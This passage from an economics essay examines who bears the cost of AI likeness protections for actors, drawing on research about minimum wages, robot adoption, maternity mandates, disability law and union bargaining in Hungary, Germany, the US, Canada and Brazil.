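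So when owners pay for AI protections, the cost can fall on very different people. If a global game publisher absorbs a replica fee, its shareholders pay. At a four-person studio, the same fee comes out of the income of the founders, who may earn less than the actor.

Who pays can also vary by neighbourhood. The City of Los Angeles adopted its own minimum wage in 2015, a year before California enacted a separate statewide law. As a result, Los Angeles County had two minimum wages for more than five years, and the city's was higher. *Who Paid Los Angeles Minimum Wage* used a survey of restaurant prices over several years to compare the two areas. Customers paid for the city's higher wage in high-income neighbourhoods, while landlords and restaurant owners paid for it in low-income ones. Some restaurants changed their menus, and some closed. Landlords bore some of the cost because a restaurant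 building cannot move to a cheaper city. The closest equivalent in film is probably the owner of a sound stage, who is left with an empty building when productions go abroad.

The German evidence also suggests that owners bore more of the cost. Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015. *The German minimum wage* compared affected and unaffected workplaces in the IAB Establishment Panel, a large annual survey of employers. Personnel costs rose significantly at the affected workplaces. Earnings, measured using sales minus bought-in inputs, fell, and the extra wage costs explained the whole fall. In Hungary, by contrast, revenue rose enough to cover most of the extra cost. One likely reason is that few firms could have absorbed an increase as large as Hungary's.

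Before Germany's minimum wage rose to €13.90 in January 2026, the ifo Institute, an economic research organisation in Munich, asked affected companies how they would respond. Half intended to raise prices, 22% planned to cut jobs and 28% expected to invest less, according to Fibre2Fashion's *German companies plan job cuts ahead of minimum wage hike* (2025). The firms stated these intentions during a public argument about the increase, and nobody has checked them against what the firms then did.

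Economists also disagree about jobs. Harasztosi and Lindner converted their result into the effect on teenagers, the measure American studies use. A 10% rise in the minimum wage would cut teenage employment by 0.2% to 0.4%. William Wascher and David Neumark, a co-author of the Israeli study, had put the same effect at 1% to 3%. The Hungarian estimate has the advantage of a larger and more lasting increase, but it comes from a poorer country with many more workers near the minimum.

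### Robots in American and German factories

Hungary's accounts show that affected firms bought more capital, but not what kind. The best evidence on robots comes from the United States. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) linked Census Bureau records of manufacturers to customs data on robot imports from 1992 to 2021. It followed about 240,000 firms, each with a single site, according to *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A firm counted as a robot adopter once it began importing robots from suppliers in Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

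States that raise their minimum wage differ in other ways from states that do not, so simply comparing them could mislead. The economists therefore compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where local economies are similar but minimum wages differ. A 10% higher minimum wage was associated with an 8.4% higher rate of robot adoption, close to the 8% they found across whole states.

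Those percentages are increases on a low starting rate. If 10 firms in every 1,000 would have adopted robots anyway, a 10% rise in the minimum wage would bring that to about 11. The study did not measure what happened to the workers. Robert Seamans, one of the economists, said in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful". Some studies abroad have found that firms with robots grow and hire.

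Counting imports also misses robots that a factory buys from an American dealer. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) raises this problem about this kind of data in general. The American study also probably misses the heaviest users, because it excludes companies with several sites. In Germany, the top 5% of robot-using plants held about half of all robots in 2018.

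Studies of other countries mostly have similar findings. *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) examined a 33.5% minimum wage increase in 2016. According to Lichtenberg, the increase led medium and large firms to use more robots, especially in industries with many routine manual jobs. Lichtenberg also cites similar results for China between 2008 and 2012.

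Germany is the least clear case. Deng and colleagues asked plants directly about their robots, which avoids the problem with imports. Of the 15,307 plants in the survey, 184 adopted robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. Plants that said they had raised wages because of the new minimum were 0.4 percentage points more likely to adopt robots, but the standard error was 0.5 points, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For manufacturing alone, Deng and colleagues report "suggestive evidence" of a link, and they describe the whole analysis as correlational.

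The sample is too small to contradict the American result. With only about 1.2% of plants adopting, an 8% increase in the adoption rate would be about 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of the standard error. The other German study challenges the American result more seriously, because it looked at all capital spending in the same survey and found no effect.

Software is a closer match for AI voices than welding arms are. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* compared American workplaces across state borders and found that after large state minimum wage increases, IT budgets rose by about 50 cents for every $100 of the workplace's earlier revenue.

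### Which workers lost routine jobs

Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, approached the question from the workers' side. They used American household survey data from 1980 to 2015 on people with no more than a high school education. To decide which jobs a machine could do, they scored each occupation by its tasks:

routine intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

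Routine tasks follow a fixed sequence that a programmer can write down. Manual tasks, such as driving a bus, require unpredictable movements, and abstract tasks require judgement. Lordan and Neumark classed occupations as automatable if they were in the top third on a score of how routine their tasks are. Machinists and typesetters scored high.

A 10% rise in the minimum wage cut the automatable share of low-skilled jobs by 0.31 percentage points, from about 30%. In manufacturing, the share fell by 0.73 points, from 41%. The effect was close to zero in shops and finance, where about 40% of low-skilled jobs were also automatable. A job that a machine could do in principle may last for years after a pay rise if no machine on the market does it well enough.

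Among factory workers, the automatable share dropped by 1.3 points for those aged 40 or over and by 0.1 points for those aged 25 or younger. The share also fell for women, but not for men as a group. Some affected workers found other jobs, but those in routine work were slightly more likely to be out of work a year later, most clearly older factory workers. There was some evidence that higher-skilled workers in the same industries gained.

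Lordan and Neumark found that routine jobs disappeared after minimum wages rose, and inferred that technology had replaced them. Their data don't record the use of machines, though, and some of the work could equally have gone abroad. When they allowed each state its own long-run trend, the estimates stayed similar in size but mostly lost statistical significance. They argue that such trends are an unreliable check over 35 years. *People versus machines in the UK* (Lordan, 2019), a British follow-up, found a modest effect overall and a larger one in recent years.

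Older workers do not always bear the loss. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studied the spread of robots in Germany, whatever its cause. New service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced. Young people entering the labour force bore most of the burden, while existing staff had more stable employment because they took on new tasks in the same plant.

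A studio hires actors for one production, so an actor whose lines go to a replica is not moved to another job in the company. The German result may therefore apply better to the crew and staff of a large game developer than to its cast.

### Pay rises and replica fees

A minimum wage makes workers more expensive, while a replica fee makes replacing them more expensive. The evidence from Hungary and American factories shows what can happen when workers become more expensive, so it applies to the general pay rises that unions win in the same deals as their AI terms, including the rises for game performers. It does not show that a replica fee speeds up replacement. A fee should slow replacement, as South Korea's cut in its tax credit for automation slowed robot installation.

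Research on patents supports both points. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that higher pay for low-skill jobs led firms to develop more automation technology, while higher pay for skilled workers could hold it back. It draws on a 2025 article about company patents by David Hémous and three colleagues. The American Ceramic Society explains that skilled workers install and run the machines, so paying them more makes automation more expensive. Conversely, when Germany's labour reforms of 2003 to 2005 created more low-wage jobs, firms exposed to the German market produced fewer automation inventions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise found that American firms filed more automation patents after larger minimum-wage rises in their home state between 1987 and 2017.

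An actor who licenses a replica is like the skilled installer, because the producer must pay for the actor's contribution to get the copy. The evidence on installers is the nearest measured parallel to a replica fee, but it is a distant one because it concerns inventions, not jobs. The University of Zurich economists who found the pattern call for research on whether it holds for AI.

When a contract combines a pay rise with a replica fee, the pay rise encourages producers to use replicas and the fee discourages them. The net effect depends on how the two are linked. Suppose a live performer costs a producer $1,300 a day, with $1,000 in union scale and $300 in travel and make-up, while a replica costs $1,100, with a $1,000 fee and $100 in processing. If the contract sets the fee equal to scale, as the 2026 film contract does for independently created replicas, a 10% rise in scale adds $100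 to both. The live performer still costs $200 more than the replica, so the producer has no new reason to switch. If the fee were fixed at $1,000, the gap would grow to $300.

A producer who uses an invented performer for $700 owes no one a fee. After the 10% rise, the invented performer is $100 cheaper relative to both the live performer and the replica. So when the alternative is an invented performer, a replica fee does act like a minimum wage, because it raises the price of work that comes from a real person and leaves the software's price unchanged. The robot studies are a reasonable guide to that comparison.

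It is hard to say how much an ordinary pay rise would affect the adoption of voice software. If adoption followed the American robot estimates, a 3% rise would increase the number of adopters by about 2.4%, from 10 firms in 1,000 to slightly more than 10.2. But robots are expensive, which discourages factories from reacting to small changes in wages. About half of the German plants that use robots have some that cost more than €50,000 each. A game studio can try a synthetic voice for very little money, so it may respond sooner and to smaller rises.

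### Dubbing, games and streaming on the Hungarian scale

In Hungary, who paid for the higher minimum wage depended mostly on whether customers could switch to a firm that did not have to pay it. Screen and voice work can be sorted in the same way, except that an actor's fee is a fixed cost, which gives a publisher little reason to raise its price. Hungarian customers paid three-quarters of the cost and firm owners paid a quarter, but for a game or a film, customers would probably pay a smaller share and owners a larger one.

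Dubbing looks most like a local service. A German dub needs performers who speak German like natives, and most of them live in German-speaking countries. If every dubbing studio in the country has to pay more, a streaming company that wants a German version has no cheaper alternative and will probably pay the increase. That would put dubbing near the row in which a 10% rise in labour costs removed about 1% of jobs. A good AI dub changes this because the company can use it without paying the higher wages. The better AI dubs get, the more the position of dubbing actors resembles that of workers in Hungary's export firms.

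Games are traded goods, so a publisher under the American union contract competes for the same players with publishers elsewhere that have never signed it, and players can easily buy a different game. A publisher that charged more to cover its voice budget would risk losing sales, as the exporters did. But voice acting is usually a small part of a game's budget, and in Hungary, firms where labour made up a smaller part of costs lost fewer jobs. The publisher can also keep its price and accept a lower profit, which an exporter with a 3% or 5% margin could hardly do for long.

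Streaming falls between local services and export industries. The largest American services make shows under the same union contracts, so a pay rise reaches them all at about the same time, as the minimum wage rise reached every café in Budapest. That gives them some room to raise subscription prices together. But a café has to employ its waiters where its customers eat, while a streaming company can film in another country and sell the show to the same subscribers at the same price. Its customers may accept higher prices, as those of a local service do, while its crews risk losing work, as export workers do. That combination hardly existed among the Hungarian firms.

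Replacing workers with AI would also look different in company accounts. Hungarian firms that replaced workers mostly bought equipment, which their accounts recorded as capital. A game studio usually rents AI voices as a service, and accounts of the Hungarian kind count rented machinery as materials. The study found that materials hardly ever replaced workers, but those materials were mainly goods and ordinary services. The much higher figure for capital is therefore the better guide to what a rented voice could do. An economist repeating the study on game companies would need to separate spending on AI services from other purchases.

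## Mandated maternity coverage: when the protected workers pay

Employers in Hungary could not recover the cost of the higher minimum wage by cutting the pay of the workers who received it. When a law requires a benefit instead, employers can cut those workers' pay, so the workers who get the benefit may pay for it. The best-known evidence comes from American laws of the 1970s that made employers' health plans cover childbirth.

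### The price of covering childbirth

Until the mid-1970s, many employers' health plans excluded childbirth or paid a fixed sum towards it, whatever the hospital charged. Gruber calculated from a 1977 national survey that at least half of insured women aged 20 to 40 had worse coverage for childbirth than for comparable illnesses. Twenty-three states banned this unequal coverage between 1975 and 1979, and Congress banned it nationwide in October 1978 with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act.

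To estimate the cost of the change, Gruber used the kind of software insurance salespeople use to quote premiums to small firms, and compared the same plan with and without maternity coverage.

| Insured worker | Type of plan | Extra cost per year (1978 dollars) | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 20–29 | Family | $360 | 4.6% |
| Woman aged 30–39 | Family | $277 | 3.5% |
| Woman aged 20–29 | Individual | $119 | 1.5% |
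| Woman aged 30–39 | Individual | $92 | 0.9% |
| Man aged 20–29 | Family | $360 | 2.9% |
| Man aged 30–39 | Family | $277 | 1.7% |

Men appear in the table because a family plan covers a man's wife. The prices look realistic. The first row comes to $984 in 1990 dollars. A normal delivery cost $4,334 on average in 1989, and a married woman in her twenties had a 17.7% chance of giving birth in a given year, so an insurer could expect to pay out $767. The premium was 28% higher, a reasonable allowance for overheads.

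Many of the affected workers had no insurance through their own job. Averaged over all of them, the predicted cost was 1.9% of wages.

### Gruber's three comparisons

Gruber studied Illinois, New Jersey and New York, whose laws took effect between July 1976 and January 1977. He compared them with Ohio, Indiana, Connecticut, Massachusetts and North Carolina, which had no such laws. The wage figures came from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of American households, and covered two years before the laws and two years after.

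The hourly pay of married women aged 20 to 40, the most expensive workers to insure, fell by 3.4% after inflation in the three states and rose by 2.8% in the others. Because the three states' economies might have been weaker in general, Gruber made the same comparison for people the laws didn't affect (everyone over 40 and single men aged 20 to 40) and subtracted the result.

| Change in real hourly pay | States with a new law | Comparison states | Difference |
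|---|---|---|---|
| Married women aged 20–40 | −3.4% | +2.8% | −6.2% |
| Over-40s and single men aged 20–40 | −1.1% | −0.3% | −0.8% |
| Difference between the groups | | | −5.4% |

Economists call this a triple difference because it compares years before and after the law, states with and without it, and workers it affected with workers it didn't. It would mislead only if something else lowered young married women's pay in those three states at the same time. After Gruber adjusted for education, experience, industry and union membership, the estimated fall was 4.3%. The standard error was 2.3 points, so the true fall could plausibly be from about zero to 9%.

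Gruber then predicted the law's cost for each worker and estimated the fall in pay as a percentage of that cost. The estimate was 214% when he spread the cost over the hours each person worked, 109% when he did not, and 156% among full-time workers alone. All three estimates are imprecise enough to be consistent with 100%, the figure Gruber settled on.

If women's pay fell by the full cost of the coverage, employers had no reason to want less of their work. Married women's total hours rose only 1.4%, as they worked 4.9% more hours a week while their employment fell by a statistically insignificant 1.6%. The premium was a fixed cost per person, which favours longer hours for fewer people.

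The results for the other affected groups are less clear. Single women aged 20 to 40 lost 4.2% in pay, but their total hours also fell by about 6%. Married men's pay fell by only 0.9%, although insuring them cost about the same share of wages as insuring married women. Gruber could not explain this, but he suggested that employers may have thought the laws made women more expensive for other reasons.

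The 1978 federal law provided a check, because states that already had a law could serve as the comparison group. Gruber compared 12 of them with 28 states where the rule was new. Married women's pay fell by 2.1% in the newly affected states, and their total hours stayed the same. Lower pay covered an estimated 59% to 90% of the cost, depending on the method, though the lowest estimate was not statistically significant.

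### Paying for leave rather than hospital bills

The most serious challenge to Gruber's interpretation came thirty years later. In *The Labor Market Impacts of America's First Paid Maternity Leave Policy* (2024), Timpe repeated the state comparison but estimated the effect separately for each of the three states. Pay fell sharply in New York and Illinois but hardly at all in New Jersey.

The three states differed in their rules on short-term disability insurance, which replaces part of a worker's wages during an illness. In New York and Illinois, insurers had to start treating childbirth as a disability at about the same time as health plans had to cover it, so women there gained paid maternity leave as well as hospital cover. New Jersey had provided paid leave through its disability scheme since 1961, so its employers faced only the new health insurance costs, and married women's pay there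 did not fall.

If Timpe is right, women in New York and Illinois paid for a new benefit, but that benefit was mostly leave. Gruber's 100% estimate would then use the wrong denominator, because he divided the fall in pay by the cost of health insurance alone. That would also explain why some of his estimates were far above 100%, and perhaps why employers spared married men the pay cut, since they could not take maternity leave. However, one state is weak evidence. Gruber had noticed the weaker result in New Jersey, and he still found a wage offset, significant at the 10% level, when he left out New York. Timpe accepts that nobody can separate the two benefits completely.

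Timpe also studied paid leave directly, using differences in when states adopted it and in the share of women who had disability insurance. The benefit was modest, usually half to two-thirds of pay for 6 to 12 weeks. In a state where all working women gained coverage, hourly pay for women aged 18 to 45 fell by 5.6 log points (roughly 5.5%) over the first five years and by 5.9 over the next five, relative to a state where none did. Men's pay did not change significantly.

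Employment also fell, by 2.6 percentage points and then by 3.9. The evidence for this is weaker because women's employment was already growing more slowly in the states with broader coverage. Adjusting for that trend cuts the first figure by about half and the second by about a third.

In New York the benefit cost about $174 a year for each woman employed, since the average payment was $3,484 in 2019 dollars and about one working woman in twenty gave birth each year. That was half a percent of earnings, but pay fell by about ten times as much. Timpe attributes much of the difference to the cost of covering for absent staff and replacing those who did not return. The fall in pay was largest in professional jobs, jobs that reward long hours and jobs where new staff take a long time to become fully productive. It was not statistically significant in other jobs.

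Employers seem to have cut pay by the amount they feared disruption from the benefit would cost them. They cut it for women of childbearing age as a group, not only for the few who took leave.

### Benefits that workers wanted and benefits that Congress imposed

In *The Labor Market Effects of Maternity Mandates*, a doctoral thesis that used Gruber's own data and programs, Gardecki (1997) raised a different objection, that some states also had rules on pregnancy outside insurance law. In 1972 the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law issued guidelines telling employers to treat pregnancy like any other temporary disability, and a number of states adopted them. According to Gardecki's dates, Connecticut and Massachusetts, two of Gruber's five comparison states, already had such rules, so they are a poor guide to what happens in states without them.

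Gardecki could not redo the 1976 comparison on this basis because too few states remained. For the federal law, the corrected estimate was a 2.4% fall in pay, close to Gruber's, but employment also fell by about two percentage points. The pay and employment estimates are both only weakly significant.

Gardecki instead dated the states by their employment rules and found a sharper contrast. Where states had adopted a rule themselves, affected women's pay fell by about 4% and the total amount of work did not change. Where Congress imposed the rule, pay did not fall significantly, but women worked about 7% fewer weeks a year. Women who had not finished high school were also 4.7 percentage points less likely to have a job.

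Gardecki's explanation is that states adopted the rule where people wanted it. Women who valued the cover accepted lower pay for it. In the other states, many women valued it less and would not take a pay cut, so employers hired fewer of them. As indirect evidence, Gardecki counted how many of four other measures favourable to women, such as an equal pay law, each state had passed. Twelve of the 15 states with a pregnancy rule had passed at least three of the four, compared with one of the nine states without a rule. This shows what legislatures supported, but the women affected may not have been equally willing to give up pay for the cover.

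### Injury insurance and the Massachusetts reform

Workers' compensation allows a sharper test in one respect, because its cost varies widely between states. In 1987 insuring a truck driver cost an employer 3% of payroll in Indiana and 21% in Minnesota. Gruber and Krueger studied five jobs with high injury rates: truck drivers, carpenters, plumbers, petrol station staff and hospital workers without professional qualifications. They compared changes in pay between about 1980 and 1987–88 with changes in each state's insurance rates.

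Gruber and Krueger estimated that about 86% of a rise in insurance costs came out of workers' pay. Separate figures that employers had reported to the government led to the same result. But the estimate fell to 56% when they added six more industries, and to 20% when they assumed that a high-wage state paid proportionally more in all five jobs. Truck drivers seem to have borne nearly the whole cost, while the estimate for plumbers had the wrong sign and a very large margin of error.

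Their estimates of the effect on jobs were negative but far from statistically significant. By their rough calculation, 15 years of rising insurance costs eliminated a little over 100,000 jobs, out of about 90 million that the insurance covered.

Gruber and Krueger also show that a simple comparison can mislead. When they ignored permanent differences between states, higher insurance costs went with higher pay in all five jobs. One likely reason is that strong unions had won both good wages and generous injury benefits. Similarly, famous actors have both the highest fees and the strongest contract terms, so a simple comparison of actors would appear to show that likeness rights raise pay.

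A more recent test is Massachusetts's 2006 health reform, which required employers with at least 11 full-time staff to offer insurance or pay $295 a year per employee, and required individuals to have insurance or pay a penalty. Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), in *Mandate-Based Health Reform and the Labor Market*, followed people who gained or lost insurance through their employer, and compared them with people in other states and in firms too small for the rule. Jobs with insurance paid $2,812 a year less than jobs without it, a gap somewhat smaller than the employer's cost of insurance. Hours differed little. Kolstad and Kowalski estimated that the reform distorted the labour market only about 8% as much as a wage tax paying for the same cover would have.

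The dollar figure is less certain than it looks, since Kolstad and Kowalski put it at $6,058 in an earlier version of the paper. In both versions it was a little less than the employer's cost, so the conclusion that workers paid for most of their insurance holds with either figure. The penalty on individuals probably helped shift the cost to workers, because someone who has to be insured anyway has a good reason to take a job that provides insurance, even at lower pay.

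### When pay did not fall: the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans discrimination against disabled people in hiring, firing and pay. It also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, such as a ramp or a changed schedule. The employment rules took effect in July 1992. An employer may not recover the cost of an accommodation by paying the disabled worker less than colleagues in the same job.

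Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist (2001), in *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, used the same household survey as Gruber and found that employment dropped sharply among disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40 once the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. The drop was larger in medium-sized firms, possibly because the law exempted small ones, and in states where disabled workers filed more discrimination complaints. Thomas DeLeire (2000), in *The Wage and Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act*, used a different survey and estimated that disabled men's employment was 7.2 percentage points lower after the law, with no change in their wages.

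The law banned discrimination in hiring too, but a rejected applicant rarely knows why the employer chose someone else. An employee who earns less than a colleague, or who loses a job, has much more evidence of discrimination. So a firm that wanted to avoid the cost of accommodation took the least legal risk by not hiring workers who would need it.

Later work disputed how much of the drop the law had caused. The surveys counted people as disabled if they said a health condition limited the work they could do. Julie Hotchkiss (2004), in *A Closer Look at the Employment Impact of the Americans with Disabilities Act*, argued that many people who were already out of work had started to describe themselves that way. This would lower the employment rate of disabled people even if employers treated everyone as before.

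In *Disaggregating Employment Protection* (2004), Christine Jolls and J.J. Prescott used the fact that some states already had similar laws before 1992. They attributed the immediate fall in employment to the accommodation requirement, not to the risk of being sued for firing someone, and concluded that the continuing decline in later years may have had other causes. The remaining effect is smaller and shorter than Acemoglu and Angrist had proposed, but it still appeared in hiring and not in pay.

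Pay fell for women in the 1970s even though American law already banned paying women less for the same job. The ban was evidently weaker in practice than on paper. Employers could have given women smaller raises without cutting anyone's wage, particularly when prices were rising quickly. The cost of accommodating a disabled worker varies far more from person to person than the cost of insuring women of the same age, so employers would find it harder to build into a pay scale.

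### Which performers would pay in wages

Together these cases suggest that workers bear the full cost of a protection through lower wages only when they value it at about what it costs, employers can tell in advance which workers have become more expensive to employ, and wages can fall.

Performers meet the second condition better than office workers do. A producer negotiates with each actor individually for a particular part, and usually knows whether a copy of that actor would be useful, for example to voice new lines for a game character in a sequel. If pay can't fall, the producer can use that knowledge to avoid the cost by casting someone else.

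How much a performer values a likeness right depends on the risk of being copied. An actor who voices a popular recurring character could lose a lot from a replica, while one with two lines in one episode may expect never to hear of the recording again. For many small parts the studio doesn't want a copy either, so the right costs it nothing and nobody has to pay. Problems arise when copying would save the studio significant money but the performer cares more about being hired today than about what happens to the recording. Crowd scenes are a plausible example.

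The table shows what would happen if a right to refuse a replica cost the studio $200 a day for each performer it would otherwise have copied. In this example, union scale is $1,000 a day and all performers value the right at its full cost. Studios book 0.5% fewer days for each 1% increase in the cost of a performer, about the response Gruber and Krueger inferred from workers' compensation. They stressed that their employment estimates were very imprecise, and casting may work differently.

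| Performer | Daily pay before | Daily pay after | Change in studio's daily cost | Change in days booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star whose contract already barred copying | $20,000 | $20,000 | None | None |
| Established supporting actor | $1,600 | $1,400 | None | None |
| Actor just above scale | $1,100 | $1,000 | +9% | −4.5% |
| Actor at scale, useful to copy | $1,000 | $1,000 | +20% | −10% |
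| Actor at scale, not worth copying | $1,000 | $1,000 | None | None |

The star pays nothing more because she or he already had the right. Similarly, a 1970s maternity law changed little for women whose health plans already covered childbirth in full. Supporting actors would pay for the right through lower wages. They earn enough for a producer to offer them less, but most could not have won the right on their own. They would break even, since the right is worth the $200 they give up.

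Actors paid the union minimum would lose work. They would lose less if studios replaced the copies they could no longer make with extra days of live work. Studios would be most likely to do this where an audience would notice a cheaper substitute.

The outcome could be worse than the table suggests for two reasons. Timpe's results imply that producers may react to a cost they fear, such as an actor withdrawing consent halfway through a sequel, even if that seldom happens. They might then offer less to every voice actor in long-running games, including those who would gladly have agreed to a replica. Casting decisions are also even harder to challenge than ordinary hiring decisions, because a producer who avoids an actor known for refusing replicas can say that someone else suited the part better.

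Gardecki's contrast between the states is more encouraging for rights that performers' unions win by bargaining. Members who went on strike partly over AI presumably value control over their likeness, so they are more likely to accept somewhat lower pay for it than to lose work. A law that gives the same right to every performer, including those who would rather have the money, is closer to the federal maternity rule. Whether union members do accept lower pay would have to be checked against past union contracts, which usually settle a right and a pay rise together.

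Gruber's method could also test these predictions. The affected group would be actors paid above scale in recurring game roles, where a replica is most useful. The comparison groups would be actors in one-off roles, corresponding to Gruber's over-40s and single men, and actors in non-union games, corresponding to his states without a law. An economist would compare the groups' fees before and after the July 2025 contract. If the strike before the contract disrupted recurring and one-off roles equally, comparing the two kinds of role would remove its effect.

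## Union contracts: whether rights are bought with pay

Performers won most of their AI protections in union bargaining, which settles pay and rights in the same talks. A union that insists on a clause about digital replicas may have to accept a smaller raise, or it may win the clause without giving up pay if the employer fears a strike. A single contract can't show which happened, because it lists only what the union got. Economists have compared thousands of contracts, looking for events that changed either what unions wanted or how hard they could push for it. The most useful evidence comes from Canada and Brazil.

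### Counting rights in Canadian contracts

*Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining* (Arold, Ash and colleagues, 2025) studies about 30,000 English-language agreements that Canadian employers and unions signed between 1986 and 2015. Canadian unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time. Managers keep every power that the agreement doesn't limit, so if workers want a say over something, their union has to get that right into the agreement.

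The economists used software to count rights by identifying the subject of each sentence (a worker, the firm, the union or a manager) and what the verb required or allowed. "Employees shall receive" marks a worker right, while "the employer shall provide" marks an obligation on the firm. Worker rights made up 23% of the clauses that the software classified. Firms' rights made up less than 1%, as one would expect where managers already hold any power the contract doesn't assign. About a quarter of the worker rights concerned scheduling. Long before generative AI, some clauses entitled workers to compensation if they lost their jobs to new technology.

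To check their measure, the economists had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, compare 24,000 pairs of clauses and pick the clause in each pair that favoured workers more. When a pair included a worker right, the model picked it 81% of the time. Employers that scored well for their treatment of staff in a management survey also had a larger share of rights in their agreements. But the measure gives every clause equal weight, so a paid wash break counts as much as a ban on layoffs.

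### What a tax rise reveals

Income tax applies to wages but not to rights, such as the right to refuse a late shift. When the tax goes up, an extra dollar of pay is worth less to the worker, while the right is worth as much as before. A union should then ask for more rights and less pay, even if its bargaining power has not changed.

Arold and colleagues used provincial tax changes in Canada to measure the trade between pay and rights. Provinces changed their tax rates at different times, and unions and employers set their renegotiation dates years in advance, so they could hardly time their talks to suit a tax change. The economists compared agreements in the same industry across provinces, after allowing for lasting differences between provinces. The share of rights followed no unusual trend before large tax rises, then rose and stayed higher afterwards. It fell after tax cuts.

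A 10% rise in the tax rate, for example from 22% to 24.2%, increased the share of rights clauses by 0.6 percentage points, or 0.23 standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between a typical agreement and one with more rights than five out of six others. In a separate survey of workers, the same tax rise went with a 1.3% fall in union members' hourly pay before tax. Dividing one by the other gives the price:

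value of one standard deviation of rights = 1.3% ÷ 0.23 ≈ 5.7% of wages

An earlier draft, *Do Words Matter?* (2024), put it at 5.4%.

The 1.3% is the weak part of the calculation. It combines two estimates, a 2.3% rise in pay for all workers and a further effect of −3.6% for union members. Their standard errors are 0.6 and 1.6 points, so the standard error of the sum must be at least about 1 point, and the true change in union pay could be zero. If union pay would otherwise have risen as fast as non-union pay, members instead gave up 3.6%, and the same division values a standard deviation of rights at about 15% of wages. Arold and colleagues caution that their figure reflects employers' costs and the two sides' bargaining strength as well as what workers think the rights are worth. The evidence that unions shift towards rights when pay becomes less valuable is much stronger than the evidence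 for how much pay those rights are worth.

Some rights, such as sick pay, are close to cash, while others, such as grievance procedures and job security, give workers control. A performer's right to refuse a replica is a control right. Taxes raised both types by similar amounts, but the estimate for control rights was less precise. A standard deviation of rights covers many clauses, so one replica clause would probably cost members much less than 5.7% of pay.

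The agreements between Chrysler and the Canadian Auto Workers include a clear trade of pay for rights. In 2008, a strong Canadian dollar had made Canadian car workers expensive compared with Americans, and the companies refused any raise. In return, the union won several rights, including a promise to keep a plant open. Three years earlier, when the industry was in crisis, the union had lost ground on both pay and rights. Unions won more rights when jobs in other industries were plentiful. When pay and rights rise or fall together, the union has probably become stronger or weaker, which makes it hard to see how much pay workers gave up for rights.

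### A court ruling that strengthened Brazilian unions

An unexpected court decision in Brazil immediately gave some unions more bargaining power. *Union Bargaining Power and the Amenity-Wage Tradeoff* (Lagos, 2024) examines whether those unions used it to win higher pay or improvements in other contract terms.

Brazilian agreements usually last a year, and until 2012 their terms lapsed on expiry unless the two sides had signed a new agreement. Even where a new agreement eventually covered the gap, talks continued for an average of nearly five months after expiry. Employers could withdraw benefits in the meantime to pressure the union. Journalists in São Paulo, for example, lost their double pay for work trips during talks that lasted almost eight months, and the new agreement left it out.

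In September 2012 the country's highest labour court ruled that an agreement's terms would stay in force until a new agreement replaced them. The ruling helped only unions whose agreement was still running that day. Many others were between agreements, often just because talks had dragged on. Lagos compared workplaces in the two situations, before and after the ruling, among employers that regularly bargained with their own unions.

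Pay rose by about 1.6% more where the agreement was still in force, and agreements gained 1.6 clauses on average. Employment hardly changed. Nearly half of the added clauses covered employment issues such as protection against dismissal.

Lagos valued the clauses by looking at which employers workers moved to and stayed with, then estimating how much of each employer's appeal came from pay and how much from each type of clause. Clauses on leave, for instance, were worth about as much as 8% higher pay. By this measure, the non-wage terms that unions won were worth another 1.3% of pay, or 45% of the total gain. Most of that value came from help with food, childcare and transport and from rules on how wages are paid, although more of the new clauses dealt with job protections. This is a reason not to assume that a replica right is worth a lot to the people who hold it.

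In an earlier draft of the study, Lagos instead found that average pay fell after the ruling and that strong unions won other terms worth more than the loss. That draft compared the affected workplaces with ones that did not bargain with a union themselves, a less similar group. The later comparison is more convincing, and Lagos (2025) reports the same pattern of higher pay, better terms and no loss of jobs. Still, whether workers appeared to trade pay for other terms or to gain both depended on the comparison group.

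### Paid by members or paid by owners

The two studies are compatible. A tax change alters what a union bargains for but not how strong it is, so members accept lower wages in exchange for extra rights. A ruling that makes the union stronger lets it win more from the employer, so pay and rights can rise together.

If a union agrees to a 3% raise and a replica right that costs the employer 1% of payroll, who bears the cost of that right depends on the raise the union would have won without it.

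| Raise the union would have won without the right | What members gave up | What the right cost the owners |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% of pay | Nothing |
| 3.5% | 0.5% of pay | 0.5% of payroll |
| 3% | Nothing | 1% of payroll |

The signed contract is identical in all three rows. To tell them apart, an economist needs data on the employer's profits and on the pay of similar workers whose union did not seek the right. If pay and rights both rose and profits did not fall, that would suggest that customers bore the cost or that workers became more productive. A drop in resignations shows that workers like the new terms, but not who paid for them.

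Lagos had good data on pay and jobs but none on profits or prices. The Brazilian evidence therefore shows that union members did not bear the main share of the cost, but not how much owners and customers each bore. Employers also recovered some of the cost, because they hired more university graduates after the ruling.

Some rights may cost nobody very much. In *Collective Bargaining for Women* (2025), Viola Corradini, Lagos and Garima Sharma studied Brazilian unions that began to prioritize women's concerns. The unions' agreements gained terms that women valued, and the researchers found no evidence that employment, wages or profits fell. They conclude that the unions had been bargaining inefficiently. A replica right that actors value at more than it costs the studio could work the same way.

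There is no good comparison group for performers, because the union negotiates for nearly everyone in a given type of work at once. The best substitute would be a record of the talks showing the employers' pay offers before and after they conceded the AI terms. If an offer dropped, or stopped rising, when the union won a replica clause, members probably gave up pay for it. Without such a record, the 3% annual raises in the actors' film contract are consistent with any row of the table.

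### Who votes on the trade

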